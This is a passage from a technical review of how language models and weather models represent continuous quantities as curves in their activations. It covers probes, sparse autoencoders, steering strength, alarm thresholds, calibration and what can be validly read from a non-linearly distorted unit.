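| Column in a table, 0 to 8 | 1 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Indentation of Python code, 0 to 5 | 2–3 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Row in a table, 0 to 14 | 1–4 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Size of a number, 0 to 8 | 4–5 | 0.54–0.69 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the single axis for bracket depth mostly separates text outside brackets from text inside them, because the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction while depth 0 stands apart. The probes were at least 99% accurate on the training tokens but only 53% to 57% accurate on new ones. That is well above the 9% expected from guessing, but too low to read depth reliably.

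Bassi and Tomar tentatively suggest that simple curves arise when a single token reveals the value, and that values that depend on other tokens need more dimensions. Brackets are an awkward example for this idea because an opening bracket looks the same at any depth.

For numbers, "size" here means the whole part of the base-10 logarithm, so numbers from 1 to 9 have size 0 and numbers from 10 to 99 have size 1. The averages showed no clear order along the main directions. Cacioli found a much cleaner logarithmic pattern, but he used numbers in short, fixed sentences. The numbers here came from web pages, where they can be prices, dates or page references.

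### What distances along a curve reflect

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that training favours curves that extend through extra dimensions because they make more functions of the quantity available to each layer. A layer begins by taking weighted sums, so in that first step it can compute any function that is a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates. To make both z and z² available, for instance, a network needs a direction for each, and the values of z then lie along a parabola.

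Modell and colleagues also ask what the distance between two points on such a curve means. They scale every activation vector to length one and assume that, for nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, through a smooth function G of d². Two vectors a and b of length one satisfy

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2G(d²).

For small d, G(d²) is approximately 1 + G′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is approximately √(−2G′(0)) · d. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that length along the curve is proportional to distance on the scale in which d is measured, so equal steps on that scale cover equal lengths of the curve, however much it bends.

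The theorem does not determine which scale that is. The spacing is even in the numbers themselves if the similarity between two numbers depends on their difference, and in their logarithms if it depends on their ratio.

Modell and colleagues found a curve in layer 7 of GPT-2 small on which the years 1900 to 1999 were almost perfectly in order. The Spearman correlation was above 0.99, but it measures only order, not spacing. Gurnee and colleagues see the same widening in Modell's curves that they found for character counts, which suggests that the spacing is not quite even.

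A different explanation starts from the text on which models learn. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed word embeddings, lists of numbers that a simple model assigns to words according to which words occur near each other. With enough dimensions, the inner product of the vectors for words i and j is approximately

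log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding both words close together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. Suppose that, for names of months, this excess depends only on the time between the two months. The paper proves that the coordinates of the months along the main directions are then sine and cosine waves.

In Wikipedia, the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the nth wave has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of e. With σ = 1, the second wave is 52% as large as the first and the third is 35% as large. The first wave arranges the months in a circle, and the shorter waves add ripples to it. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can estimate the year roughly from the longest wave, which rises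 over most of the range, and more precisely by adding the shorter waves.

The predicted curves closely resemble those that Karkada and colleagues found in word embeddings and in the inner layers of a large language model. The proof covers only the embeddings, because a language model also learns from patterns longer than word pairs. The shape survived in embeddings of moderate size even after the group removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words, presumably including "snow" and "harvest", also occur more often at certain times of year.

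This account and Modell's theorem differ over short distances. If similarity falls as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is now the gap between two years, the squared distance between their vectors is about 2Δ/σ for small gaps. The vectors for years four apart are then only about twice as far from each other as those for consecutive years, because the full curve changes direction at every step. Modell's theorem does not apply because this similarity function is not smooth at zero. A model with limited dimensions must keep only the longest waves, which smooths the curve and, on a circle, also makes the spacing even.

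### Temperature in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) mapped how layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represents several everyday quantities. They used 150 sentences of the form "Today it's 75 degrees Fahrenheit outside" for temperature and 99 of the form "They are 40 years old" for age, along with sets for colours, days, years and other quantities. Principal component analysis showed a smooth shape in each case. Temperature and age formed open curves, and days of the week formed a loop.

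The group tested whether the model uses the temperature curve. They divided the temperatures into equal ranges, averaged the activations in each, and moved a sentence's activations step by step from one average to the next. They then let the model continue the sentence after "which is". The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly along the path, so position on the curve affects how the model describes the weather.

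Bhalla and colleagues do not report how evenly the temperatures are spaced, so it is unknown whether this scale is linear in Fahrenheit. Every sentence also contained a numeral, so part of the curve may reflect the number's size or spelling rather than the temperature. Sentences in Celsius would help separate the two. If the curve reflects temperature, 30 °C should lie near 86 °F rather than near 30 °F.

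### Sparse autoencoders on a curve

The group's main question was how such a curve appears through a sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates each list of activations x as

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … ,

where the directions Dᵢ come from a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. The coefficients zᵢ are never negative, and only a few of them differ from zero for any one input. Researchers usually interpret each direction separately, but for a curve this can be misleading.

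In *capture*, a small fixed group of directions spans the space that contains the curve, and all of them have nonzero coefficients at nearly every point. The quarter circle needs only two directions, with coefficients cos θ and sin θ. At 20 °C both coefficients are 0.71, and together they give the exact position.

In *tiling*, different directions cover different parts of a quantity's range, like the three units that peak at 10, 20 and 30 °C. A researcher who examines only one of these units might label it "mild weather" and miss that it is part of a temperature scale. Shattering is the extreme form of tiling, in which the parts hardly overlap.

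*Dilution* is a messier form of tiling in which many redundant directions overlap, some respond to several separate stretches of the curve, and no small group accounts for all of it.

In a test with artificial data, the researchers mixed known curves and surfaces, four at a time. The autoencoder captured these shapes best when it could use about four directions per input. It broke them into pieces when allowed fewer directions and diluted them when allowed more.

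The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder for Llama on 500 million tokens. None captured the curves compactly. As the researchers allowed more directions for each curve, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is a sign of dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Different autoencoders split the same curve into different directions but produced largely the same overall shape.

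Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting groups of directions. To find the groups without knowing the quantity in advance, they used a statistical model of which directions tend to be active together and which exclude each other. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new group representing how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Grouping directions by similarity worked poorly, because neighbouring stretches of a curve can have quite different directions. They consider their method a workaround, since directions that respond to several things distort the statistics.

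### Probes that learn the scale

A linear probe for temperature in Celsius tests only whether the layer contains that particular scale in linear form. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, also learns which function of the quantity to predict. For inputs with activations xᵢ and known values zᵢ, it chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimise

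Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The second term penalizes large weights and the third penalizes sharp bends in f. The probe also requires f to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would fit perfectly. If the layer contained only u, the best f would be u, shifted and rescaled, so the probe would recover the distortion from thermometer readings without assuming the tanh form in advance.

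A curve needs several such functions. After finding the first, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on for as long as the activations predict the results on held-out data. A second regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each function fₖ, and the curve is then u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. At every layer, the function that the activations predicted best was nearly the year itself. This is evidence that the main scale for years does not bend as u does, although the range is too short to distinguish a year from its logarithm. Further functions helped to separate the decades.

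For places in the United States, by contrast, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and after rotation many functions singled out individual states. A probe for only the two coordinates would have missed the information that the layer stores most precisely.

Adding vectors from the learned year curve to a title's activations made the model more likely to give a release year within two years of the chosen year. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20. The method assumes that the target quantity, such as temperature, contributes to the activations independently of everything else in the text. It also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

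Another approach uses a separate probe for each of several values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) call a set of these probes linear field probes, following Yocum and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that curve, so its activations must contain an estimate of the mean.

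As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. Probes for nine values of the mean identified the correct value 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Interpolating between the other probes could produce one for 350, so the probes form a continuous family. A probe that separated 300 from 350 became less useful for other neighbouring pairs the further away they were, whereas the same direction would separate every pair if the activations lay on a straight line.

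Sarfati and colleagues also distinguish the curve on which the activations lie from the probe directions that best read out the mean. These directions can form a simple pattern even when the curve is complicated, so the geometry of a set of probes does not show the shape of the curve.

They then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500. Pushing the activations halfway along the straight line towards 700 gave predictions centred near 500 but spread far too widely. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. The quarter circle shows how this can happen. The midpoint between the points for 0 and 40 °C is (0.5, 0.5), but the point for 20 °C is (0.71, 0.71). No temperature produces the midpoint, so later layers may respond to it in unexpected ways.

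### What "linear representation" can mean

The linear representation hypothesis is the most common assumption about how language models store concepts. The name covers several claims, and whether these curves refute the hypothesis depends on which one is meant. The running example and the evenly spaced quarter circle show how one of these claims can be true when another is false.

| Claim | Unit u alone | Quarter circle |
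|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum gives the temperature in Celsius | To within about 2.4 °C | To within about 0.7 °C |
| All temperatures lie along one direction | Yes | No |
| Each ten-degree step adds the same vector | No | No |
| Temperature's contribution simply adds to those of other quantities | Possible | Possible |

A linear probe reads the quarter circle more accurately than it reads u, even though only u satisfies the claim about a single direction. A linear probe also succeeds on the character counts, although the model stores and uses a six-dimensional curve.

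Bhalla and colleagues argue that their findings fall outside the hypothesis. They describe it as the claim that a network represents each concept by one direction, and that one can read the concept's value with a weighted sum and change it by adding vectors. A curve contradicts the first part of this claim. Sarfati's experiment also counts against the last part, at least for a fixed vector, since pushing in a straight line changed the spread as well as the mean.

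Modell replies that curves in several dimensions are compatible with the hypothesis. He defines it more loosely, as the idea that networks make important features available through weighted sums. In his view, the shape of a curve determines which features those are. His earlier paper with Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley gives a version in which each concept has its own subspace instead of a single direction. An activation is a sum of one vector from each subspace, and each vector may move along a curve as its concept's value changes. Sarfati and colleagues take a similar position. They doubt that a single direction can describe their data, but call the whole family of values "linearly represented" because linear probes can read it.

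Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The broader version protects the hypothesis but barely constrains a curve's shape or spacing, because every curve lies in some subspace. It still rules out interaction between concepts. The temperature curve should keep its shape whatever else the sentence is about, and other concepts should at most shift it.

There is little evidence on whether the contributions add or interact. Modell's probe assumes that they add, and Bhalla and colleagues adopt the same model without claiming that it holds for networks. Yuchi and colleagues' probes transfer poorly between decimals and scientific notation, which might be a sign of interaction. But if the notation only added a constant vector, that could also shift a probe's predictions and lower its R². Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the two curves after removing the shift.

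## What can be read from a distorted unit, and what happens when it is changed

Most statements about temperature concern amounts, such as how much warmer one day was than another, and a hidden unit with an unknown distortion supports fewer of them than a thermometer does. Suppose a researcher knows that a unit encodes temperature, so that its distortion φ is monotone, but has no thermometer readings from which to measure φ. By Stevens's reasoning about ordinal scales, the researcher can safely make a statement if it stays true under every φ the unit could have.

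### Statements that survive an unknown distortion

Equal activations mean equal temperatures, whatever φ is. The researcher can also put days in order of temperature if they know whether the activation rises or falls with temperature. They can find this out by comparing the activations on two days when they know which was hotter. They can then work out anything that depends only on order, such as which day was the hottest or whether the temperature was rising at noon. Even without knowing the direction, they can tell whether one day's temperature lay between those of two others.

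In the running example, u = tanh((T − 20)/15), familiar kinds of statement fare as follows:

| Statement about temperature | In the activations of u | Safe without knowing φ? |
|---|---|---|
| Two days were equally warm | Equal activations | Yes |
| Tuesday was warmer than Monday | Higher activation on Tuesday | Yes, once the direction is known |
| Of days at 10, 20 and 40 °C, the median is the 20 °C day | The same day has the median activation | Yes |
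| A day was warmer than 30 °C | Activation above 0.583 | Yes, given the activation at 30 °C |
| The rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 30 to 40 °C | 0.583 against 0.287 | No |
| The rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice the rise from 20 to 30 °C | 1.49 times as large | No |
| The mean of 20 and 40 °C is 30 °C | The mean activation corresponds to 27 °C | No |

The last three statements would all hold if φ were affine. Averages are perhaps the easiest to get wrong, because researchers average activations so often. The activations at 20 and 40 °C are 0 and 0.870, so their mean is 0.435, which corresponds to 20 + 15 artanh(0.435) = 27.0 °C rather than the true mean of 30 °C. The curve is flatter at the hot end, so the 40 °C day raises the mean activation by too little.

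Averaging activations can even reverse a comparison. Suppose one town has a day at 20 °C and a day at 40 °C, while another has two days at 28 °C. The first town is warmer on average, but its mean activation is lower, at 0.435 compared with 0.488. Converting each activation to a temperature before averaging avoids this error, but it requires knowing the curve that relates the two. Averaging activations is much safer when every reading belongs to the same value, as when Cacioli averaged a model's activations for one number over five sentences.

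A distortion can also make independent effects look as if they interact. Suppose direct sunshine always warms a sensor by 10 °C. This raises u by 0.583 if the sensor starts at 10 °C, and by 0.287 if it starts at 30 °C. Someone comparing activations would conclude that sunshine has about twice the effect on cool days.

### Changing the activation

Researchers also change activations while a network is running, to find out what a unit does or to control the output. The most common method of steering, as this is called, is to add a fixed amount to the activation. In this example, the later layers compute electricity demand from the temperature T as 40 + 0.05(T − 20)² megawatts. The table shows how adding 0.2 to u changes the temperature and the demand.

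| Activation before | Temperature before (°C) | Change in temperature (°C) | Change in demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | 26.4 | +4.0 | +3.4 |
| 0.7 | 33.0 | +9.1 | +15.9 |
| 0.85 | 38.8 | None exists | None exists |

A small push of size δ changes the temperature by about 15δ/(1 − u²), so the same push changes it more where the curve is flatter. Demand grows even more unevenly, because the formula for demand is also curved. In the last row, the push brings the activation to 1.05, which no temperature can produce. A trained network would still output something, but its training gives no indication of what that output would be.

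Multiplying the activation is no safer. Multiplying u by 1.5 turns 30 °C into 40.3 °C and 10 °C into −0.3 °C, but leaves 20 °C unchanged because u happens to be zero there.

Copying an activation from another run, as in the interchange interventions that Sutter and colleagues studied, avoids the problem. If the copied activation comes from a day at 40 °C, the later layers compute the demand for 40 °C whatever φ is. Replacing a unit's activation with its average over the data, a common way to remove the unit's influence, does not avoid the problem. If the data are split equally between days at 20 and 40 °C, this sets the temperature to 27 °C instead of the true average of 30 °C.

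### Steering strengths

To steer a language model, researchers usually multiply a direction by a strength α and add the result to a whole layer's activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the length of activation vectors varies considerably between layers and models, so the same α can have almost no effect in one and an overwhelming effect in another. It therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation vector's length at that point, and claims that this fraction has the same meaning across layers and models.

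Changing an activation by a fixed fraction keeps the relative size of the change the same, but the effect on a quantity stored on a non-linear scale still depends on its starting value. If a layer contained only u, adding 20% to the activation would raise the temperature by 3.0 °C from 30 °C, but by 12.7 °C from 36.5 °C.

Stronger steering does not always produce more of the intended behaviour either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an experiment that steered personality traits at strengths from 1 to 20. The traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the answers dropped sharply throughout. Part of the reason could be that steering creates activations that no ordinary input produces, like 1.05 in the example. Following a measured curve through activation space, as Bhalla and colleagues did for temperature in Llama, should keep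 the activations closer to their normal range.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how the effect of steering changes with its strength, both in chat and when the same models worked as agents with tools. A common summary is the ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Someone who tested only one strength could therefore conclude that models are easier or harder to steer as agents than in chat, depending on the strength they chose.

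Pinto recommends comparing the strengths that produce half the maximum effect. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B reached that point at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, whereas Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more. An attempt to predict these shifts for new cases failed, so for now one has to measure the curve separately in each setting.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) provides some theory for such curves. According to Pinto, in its simplified model the response to strength is a tanh curve whose position along the strength axis depends on the context. This resembles the running example, but the curve describes everything that happens between the push and the output. It could flatten because a probability cannot exceed 1, even if the model stored the concept on a linear scale. The experiments therefore show that the same strength has different effects in different settings, but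 they do not show that a distorted unit is the cause.

### Alarm thresholds

An alarm that triggers above a certain activation is one of the safer uses of a distorted unit. If 35 °C corresponds to an activation of u = 0.762, an alarm set at that value triggers exactly when the temperature exceeds 35 °C. This works under any monotone distortion, but someone first has to find the activation that corresponds to 35 °C.

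Choosing a round number instead can lead to large errors. A cut-off of 0.90 corresponds to 42.1 °C, 0.95 to 47.5 °C and 0.99 to 59.7 °C. Near the top of the range, adjusting the cut-off by 0.05 changes the alarm temperature by more than 5 °C, compared with less than 1 °C near 20 °C. Retraining the network can also change φ, so the old cut-off may no longer correspond to 35 °C.

One can set an alarm's cut-off without thermometer readings by choosing the activation that only 1% of past days exceeded. If the unit rises with temperature, those days are also the warmest 1%. The alarm then detects unusually warm days, which in a cool town may not be dangerously hot.

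An alarm on average activations is less reliable. Suppose the researcher sets it to 0.488, the activation for 28 °C, and applies it to two-day averages. It will not trigger for one day at 20 °C and one at 40 °C, although their mean temperature is 30 °C. An alarm that checked each day separately would trigger on the 40 °C day.

### The objection that no information is lost

Apart from the effects of noise and rounding, the distortion is harmless for anyone who knows the curve, and for later layers that have learned to undo it, because u determines the temperature exactly. Khemakhem and colleagues similarly suggest that the remaining freedom may not matter in many applications.

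The objection fails for someone who reads sizes directly from the activations. An activation of 0.435 means 27.0 °C in u, but 31.4 °C in the cubed scale from the electricity example, v = ((T − 20)/15)³. We can't tell which is right from the activation alone. The later layers can decode u, but that doesn't help a person who adds 0.2 to it without knowing how many degrees that is. The distortion does no harm when ranking days by temperature, but a claim about degrees requires either the curve or a method that doesn't need it.

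### Calibration and comparison

The most direct remedy is calibration, which means fitting the unit's curve at known temperatures and using it to convert new activations. This works well between the known temperatures but can fail badly beyond them. For example, the formula

T = 20 + 12.4u + 14.0u³

fits the running example almost exactly at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C, and is never off by more than about 0.7 °C in between. At a true temperature of 60 °C it gives 46 °C, which is close to the highest value it can give for any activation of u. A monotone fit that assumes no formula avoids this false precision. If the activation is above 0.870, it shows only that the temperature is above 40 °C.

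Calibrating the unit requires temperature measurements. Someone has to repeat the calibration after retraining and check that the unit still depends on temperature alone when conditions change.

Without any measurements, a researcher can still compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and plotting one unit's activation against the other's. If one network stores u and the other stores v, the points lie on the curve v = artanh(u)³. This curve converts activations from one network to the other, so a cut-off of 0.583 in the first becomes 0.296 in the second. It also shows that averages are not comparable. For days at 20 and 40 °C, the mean activation corresponds to 27.0 °C in the first network and 35.9 °C in the second.

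The comparison cannot provide degrees, and it cannot detect a distortion that both networks share. If both store u, the result is a perfectly straight line. This could happen in practice, because networks trained on similar data can develop similar curves.

### Training a unit on the human scale

One can try to impose the scale during training instead of measuring it afterwards. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, whose training data include labels for chosen concepts. The network has to perform its main task and also make each concept predictable from a hidden unit assigned to that concept.

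This requirement alone does not guarantee a linear scale. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a general version in which a small network, the concept head, predicts the concept from the unit. If the head is non-linear, it can undo a distortion just as later layers can.

For yes-or-no concepts, the head is usually a sigmoid, which converts the activation into a probability. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite activation. To set a concept to "yes" and observe the effect, Koh and colleagues therefore set the unit to the 95th percentile of its activations, and they used the 5th percentile for "no". These percentiles depend on the data, so the same setting can change the activation more in one network than in another.

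A further problem is that the unit may contain information about things other than its concept. Almudévar and colleagues address this by penalizing the difference between the unit's activation and a target calculated from the label. For a continuous concept c, the target is 3c. Training on temperatures in Celsius would therefore push the unit towards a scale that is linear in Celsius. Their accuracy comparisons use only yes-or-no concepts, so they do not show how close to linear such a scale becomes in practice.

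The method requires labels for every concept and often lowers accuracy on the main task. On MPI3D, a set of images in which the chosen concepts leave out information that the task needs, accuracy fell from 99.9% in an ordinary concept bottleneck to 24.9% at the strictest penalty. On three sets of photographs, it fell by two to four percentage points. This is a drawback for anyone who needs the predictions, though Almudévar and colleagues do not consider it a defect, because the ordinary bottleneck's extra accuracy came from information that the concept units were not supposed to contain.

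*AnyBottle* (2026) converts continuous concepts to percentiles, a less demanding scale. A distortion that preserves order does not change percentiles, so the conversion removes both the distortion and the human unit. The percentile version needed fewer concepts than a yes-or-no version on every data set, which suggests that order alone is useful for classification.

### Decoding weather models with their own decoders

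A network that outputs a physical quantity must contain a conversion from its internal scale to physical units. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion in the weather models GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. In each model, an encoder turns the current and previous weather into activations, 16 to 48 processing blocks modify them in sequence, and a decoder turns the result into a forecast of temperature, wind and other variables.

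The method stops the model after an early block and sends the activations x straight to the decoder. Without correction, this gives unphysically large values for some variables, because early activations are not in the form the decoder normally receives. The researchers therefore trained an affine translator, Wx + b, for each block to predict the model's final activations from the earlier ones. They trained each translator on about 1,170 forecasts for 2020, and it applies the same W and b everywhere on the globe.

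With translators, the forecast error was much lower at every depth in all three models, and nearly every additional block reduced it. Even activations from before the first block produced a useful forecast. The table compares the squared error of this early forecast with that of a persistence forecast, which assumes the weather will not change. It also gives the correlation between the temperature changes in the early forecast and those in the full one.

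| Model | Error, share of persistence, most variables | Correlation for temperature at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 30–70% | 0.94 |
| Aurora | 50–85% | 0.45 |
| ArchesWeather | 60–80% | 0.46 |

Because the decoded values are in physical units, they show how large a change each block makes. In an example forecast, GraphCast's first blocks changed the geopotential, which is closely related to the height of a pressure level, by up to about 300 m²/s², while the late blocks changed it by only about 40 m²/s².

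These numbers describe the forecast that one can extract at each stage, which may not be what the layer stores. Beylich and colleagues credit the early forecast to the encoder and decoder, but part of its accuracy could come from the translator, which learns to predict the final activations. The 48 evaluation forecasts also come from 2020, the same year as the translators' training data.

An affine translator cannot correct a scale whose curvature differs between layers. Suppose an early layer stores (T − 20)/15 and the final layer stores u, which the decoder converts to degrees. For the five temperatures of the running example, the best translator multiplies the early activation by about 0.70. The decoder then gives 27.5 °C for a true 30 °C and 44.8 °C for a true 40 °C. When the true temperature is above about 41.5 °C, the translated activation is greater than 1, which does not correspond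 to any temperature.

Beylich and colleagues found that translation made the patterns of variation in different layers much more alike, and they attribute the remaining differences to non-linear changes. They also warn that their similarity measure can miss features that vary little but matter physically. The decoded forecasts were good, which suggests that affine changes account for much of the difference between layers. But the forecasts are weak evidence of how an individual unit represents temperature, because the decoder can undo any non-linear distortion in the final layer.

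The approach also works only for quantities that the network outputs. The electricity network's decoder would produce megawatts even if an inner layer encoded temperature.

### Order and size in other Earth models

*In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (O'Malley, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that predicts underground temperatures from 20 nearby borehole measurements. The model outputs a probability for each of 128 temperature ranges, so its predictions are in degrees. In the United States, they are off by 4.7 °C on average. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also represents properties it was never given, such as the thickness of the Earth's crust.

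They trained linear probes for these properties on the activations of the last layer, then shifted the activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the predicted temperature rose or fell. For 39 properties, physics implies which way the temperature should change. A thicker crust, for example, should mean a lower temperature, other things being equal. The predicted temperature changed in the expected direction for 37 of the 39, compared with 19 or 20 by chance and 26 for a simpler version of the model.

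This test concerns order, so its result does not depend on whether the model stores crustal thickness in kilometres or on another scale. For the same reason, it does not show how many degrees the temperature changes per kilometre of crust. A probe's accuracy is not enough on its own, since the simpler model's probes often had a higher R² but its temperature changes agreed with physics less often.

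The test has a weakness, however, because only a linear output layer follows the activations that the group changed. If thicker crust goes with lower temperatures in the data, a probe for thickness may partly measure the predicted temperature itself. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction would then automatically change the temperature with the expected sign. O'Malley and colleagues show that for 73 of 80 properties, the activations improve the probe's predictions even when the model's predicted temperature and other simple information are already included. The activations therefore contain additional information about these properties, but this does not establish that it caused the temperature changes.

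Some claims about weather models are weaker than the claim that a model's internal values keep the order of a physical quantity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) compared maps of GraphCast's activations with weather maps and found a direction whose pattern resembles that of humidity, most clearly at low latitudes. They call this a qualitative association and do not claim that equal steps along the direction mean equal changes in humidity.

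MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast and named the resulting features by their patterns. One feature follows the extent of Arctic sea ice over the year, although sea ice is neither an input nor an output of the model. They note that this is only a correlation. GraphCast's own decoder cannot convert the feature to square kilometres because it has no output for ice.

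Their best-studied feature is active around tropical cyclones. Its average activity over three years closely matches a map of where cyclones occur. The average is good evidence about location, but a region with a few violent storms could have the same average as one with many weak ones. The feature had an F1 score of 0.48 for detecting cyclones at individual places and times, compared with 0.01 for the best single hidden unit.

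To test whether the feature affects the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied it by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 in forecasts of Hurricane Ida. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower central pressure. Wind and pressure stayed in physical balance for moderate factors, but at 1.5 the storm grew without limit, which is unphysical.

This supports the claim that more of the feature means a stronger storm, but it does not show how much stronger. The model applied the factor at each of 40 forecast steps, each starting from the storm altered by the previous step, so a factor of 1.05 does not mean a storm that is 5% stronger. The paper also plots the feature against the central pressure of recorded storms, but does not fit a curve that would convert an activation into a pressure or a wind speed.
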